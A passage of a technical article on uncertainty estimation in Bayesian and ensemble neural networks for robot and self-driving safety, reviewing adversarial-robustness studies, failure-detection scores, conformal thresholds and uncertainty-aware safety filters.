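The original code averaged the slopes of the separate networks instead of attacking their average prediction. It also applied the softmax function twice, and very large scores caused numerical errors that set many of the slopes to zero. In the original results, random changes to the pixels reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network to 85 per cent, a larger drop than either attack caused. An attack that does less damage than random changes of the same size is probably not working properly.

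Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but the networks tested are evidently far from meeting its conditions. In their experiments, Bayesian networks were no more robust than deterministic ones. With one architecture, repeated steps reduced the accuracy of four kinds of Bayesian network on the digits to between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent, against 1.1 per cent for a deterministic one.

Braking when uncertain helps against an attack only if the attacked inputs look uncertain to the controller. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain ones first. On their scale, perfect detection scores 87.5 and random rejection scores 50. Under an attack designed to cause errors and lower uncertainty, three approximate methods scored between 18 and 29 on every set of images. They did worse than chance because the attacked images looked more certain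 than the clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 on images of digits but only 41 on images of clothing.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) finds that an attacker can raise or lower the uncertainty, and that raising it is easier. If a car brakes when uncertainty is high, an attacker might therefore find it easier to make it stop unnecessarily than to lead it into danger. All these experiments used image classifiers and attackers with detailed knowledge of the network, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed on a moving car. But they remove the main experimental support for the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust.

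### Recent measures of doubt

Recent work on robots still uses disagreement as a warning of failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement across a small ensemble of large policies that generate whole movements. Its method was 8 percentage points more accurate at detecting failures than existing methods.

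Keller and colleagues show that an alarm may not need several networks at all. They leave a trained policy unchanged and compare its internal representation of the current situation with those from its training demonstrations. With a single demonstrated situation, their score for a new one at distance $r$ is

$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2/\ell^2}}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 at the demonstrated situation, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and almost 1 at $3\ell$. In this formula, doubt always grows with distance from the data, although the policy's internal representation can still place an unfamiliar scene close to a familiar one.

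On simulated household tasks, this score performed about as well as disagreement between two policies and was up to about 50 times faster to compute. It involves no distribution over weights. However, Keller and colleagues found that the standard tests mainly measure how well a score identifies which tasks the demonstrations cover, and much less how well it predicts which attempts at the same task will fail.

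Any such score still needs a threshold, which engineers often set by conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer records 99 scores in familiar situations and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next familiar situation comes from the same source as those 99, its score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5 per cent. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the system will detect unfamiliar hazards. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses conformal thresholds that change over the course of a task to detect failures, with no failures in the training data.

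In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found that a safety filter based on a learned model can confidently mistake an unfamiliar danger for a safe situation. They therefore treat high uncertainty as a hazard in itself and use reachability analysis to steer a robot arm away before it enters uncertain states, rather than only raising an alarm. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats leaving the region where its model is sufficiently certain as a failure. These filters can act before the robot is in trouble, but they may also forbid harmless actions that the data do not cover.

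*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that it is hard even to say what counts as unfamiliar for policies trained partly on internet data, and that an estimate has to isolate the uncertainty that matters for the task. A new tablecloth pattern may be very unfamiliar to a robot but have no effect on whether it drops the glass.

### What sampling at run time contributes

The controllers of Kahn, Menda, Michelmore, Jones and their colleagues take the average action, the most likely one or the one that minimizes a cost function. They use the draws of weights or the ensemble only to measure uncertainty, and none chooses an action from a single draw. Their results are therefore evidence for acting on uncertainty, but not for steering a machine with sampled weights.

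The uncertainty measurement doesn't have to be random either. *BC-MPPI* (2025), which uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether planned movements will break a constraint, treats the network's mean and variance as a fixed product that engineers can test like other software. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble's variance to decide whether a policy is ready for a real robot. But a fixed set of 200 networks takes about 200 times as much computation at each step as one network, and a verifier has to analyse all of them to prove when the alarm will sound.

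Using the same weight samples to steer and to measure uncertainty can make the uncertainty alarm less sensitive. Samples from the certified weight boxes of Lechner and colleagues have less spread than samples from the full posterior, so their outputs differ less, even where the data provide little information. It is better to steer with the mean weights, which lie inside the certified box, and to measure uncertainty with samples from the full posterior that are never used to control the car. The existing proof then covers all the steering, but the engineer still has to prove that braking when the alarm sounds keeps the car inside the invariant set.
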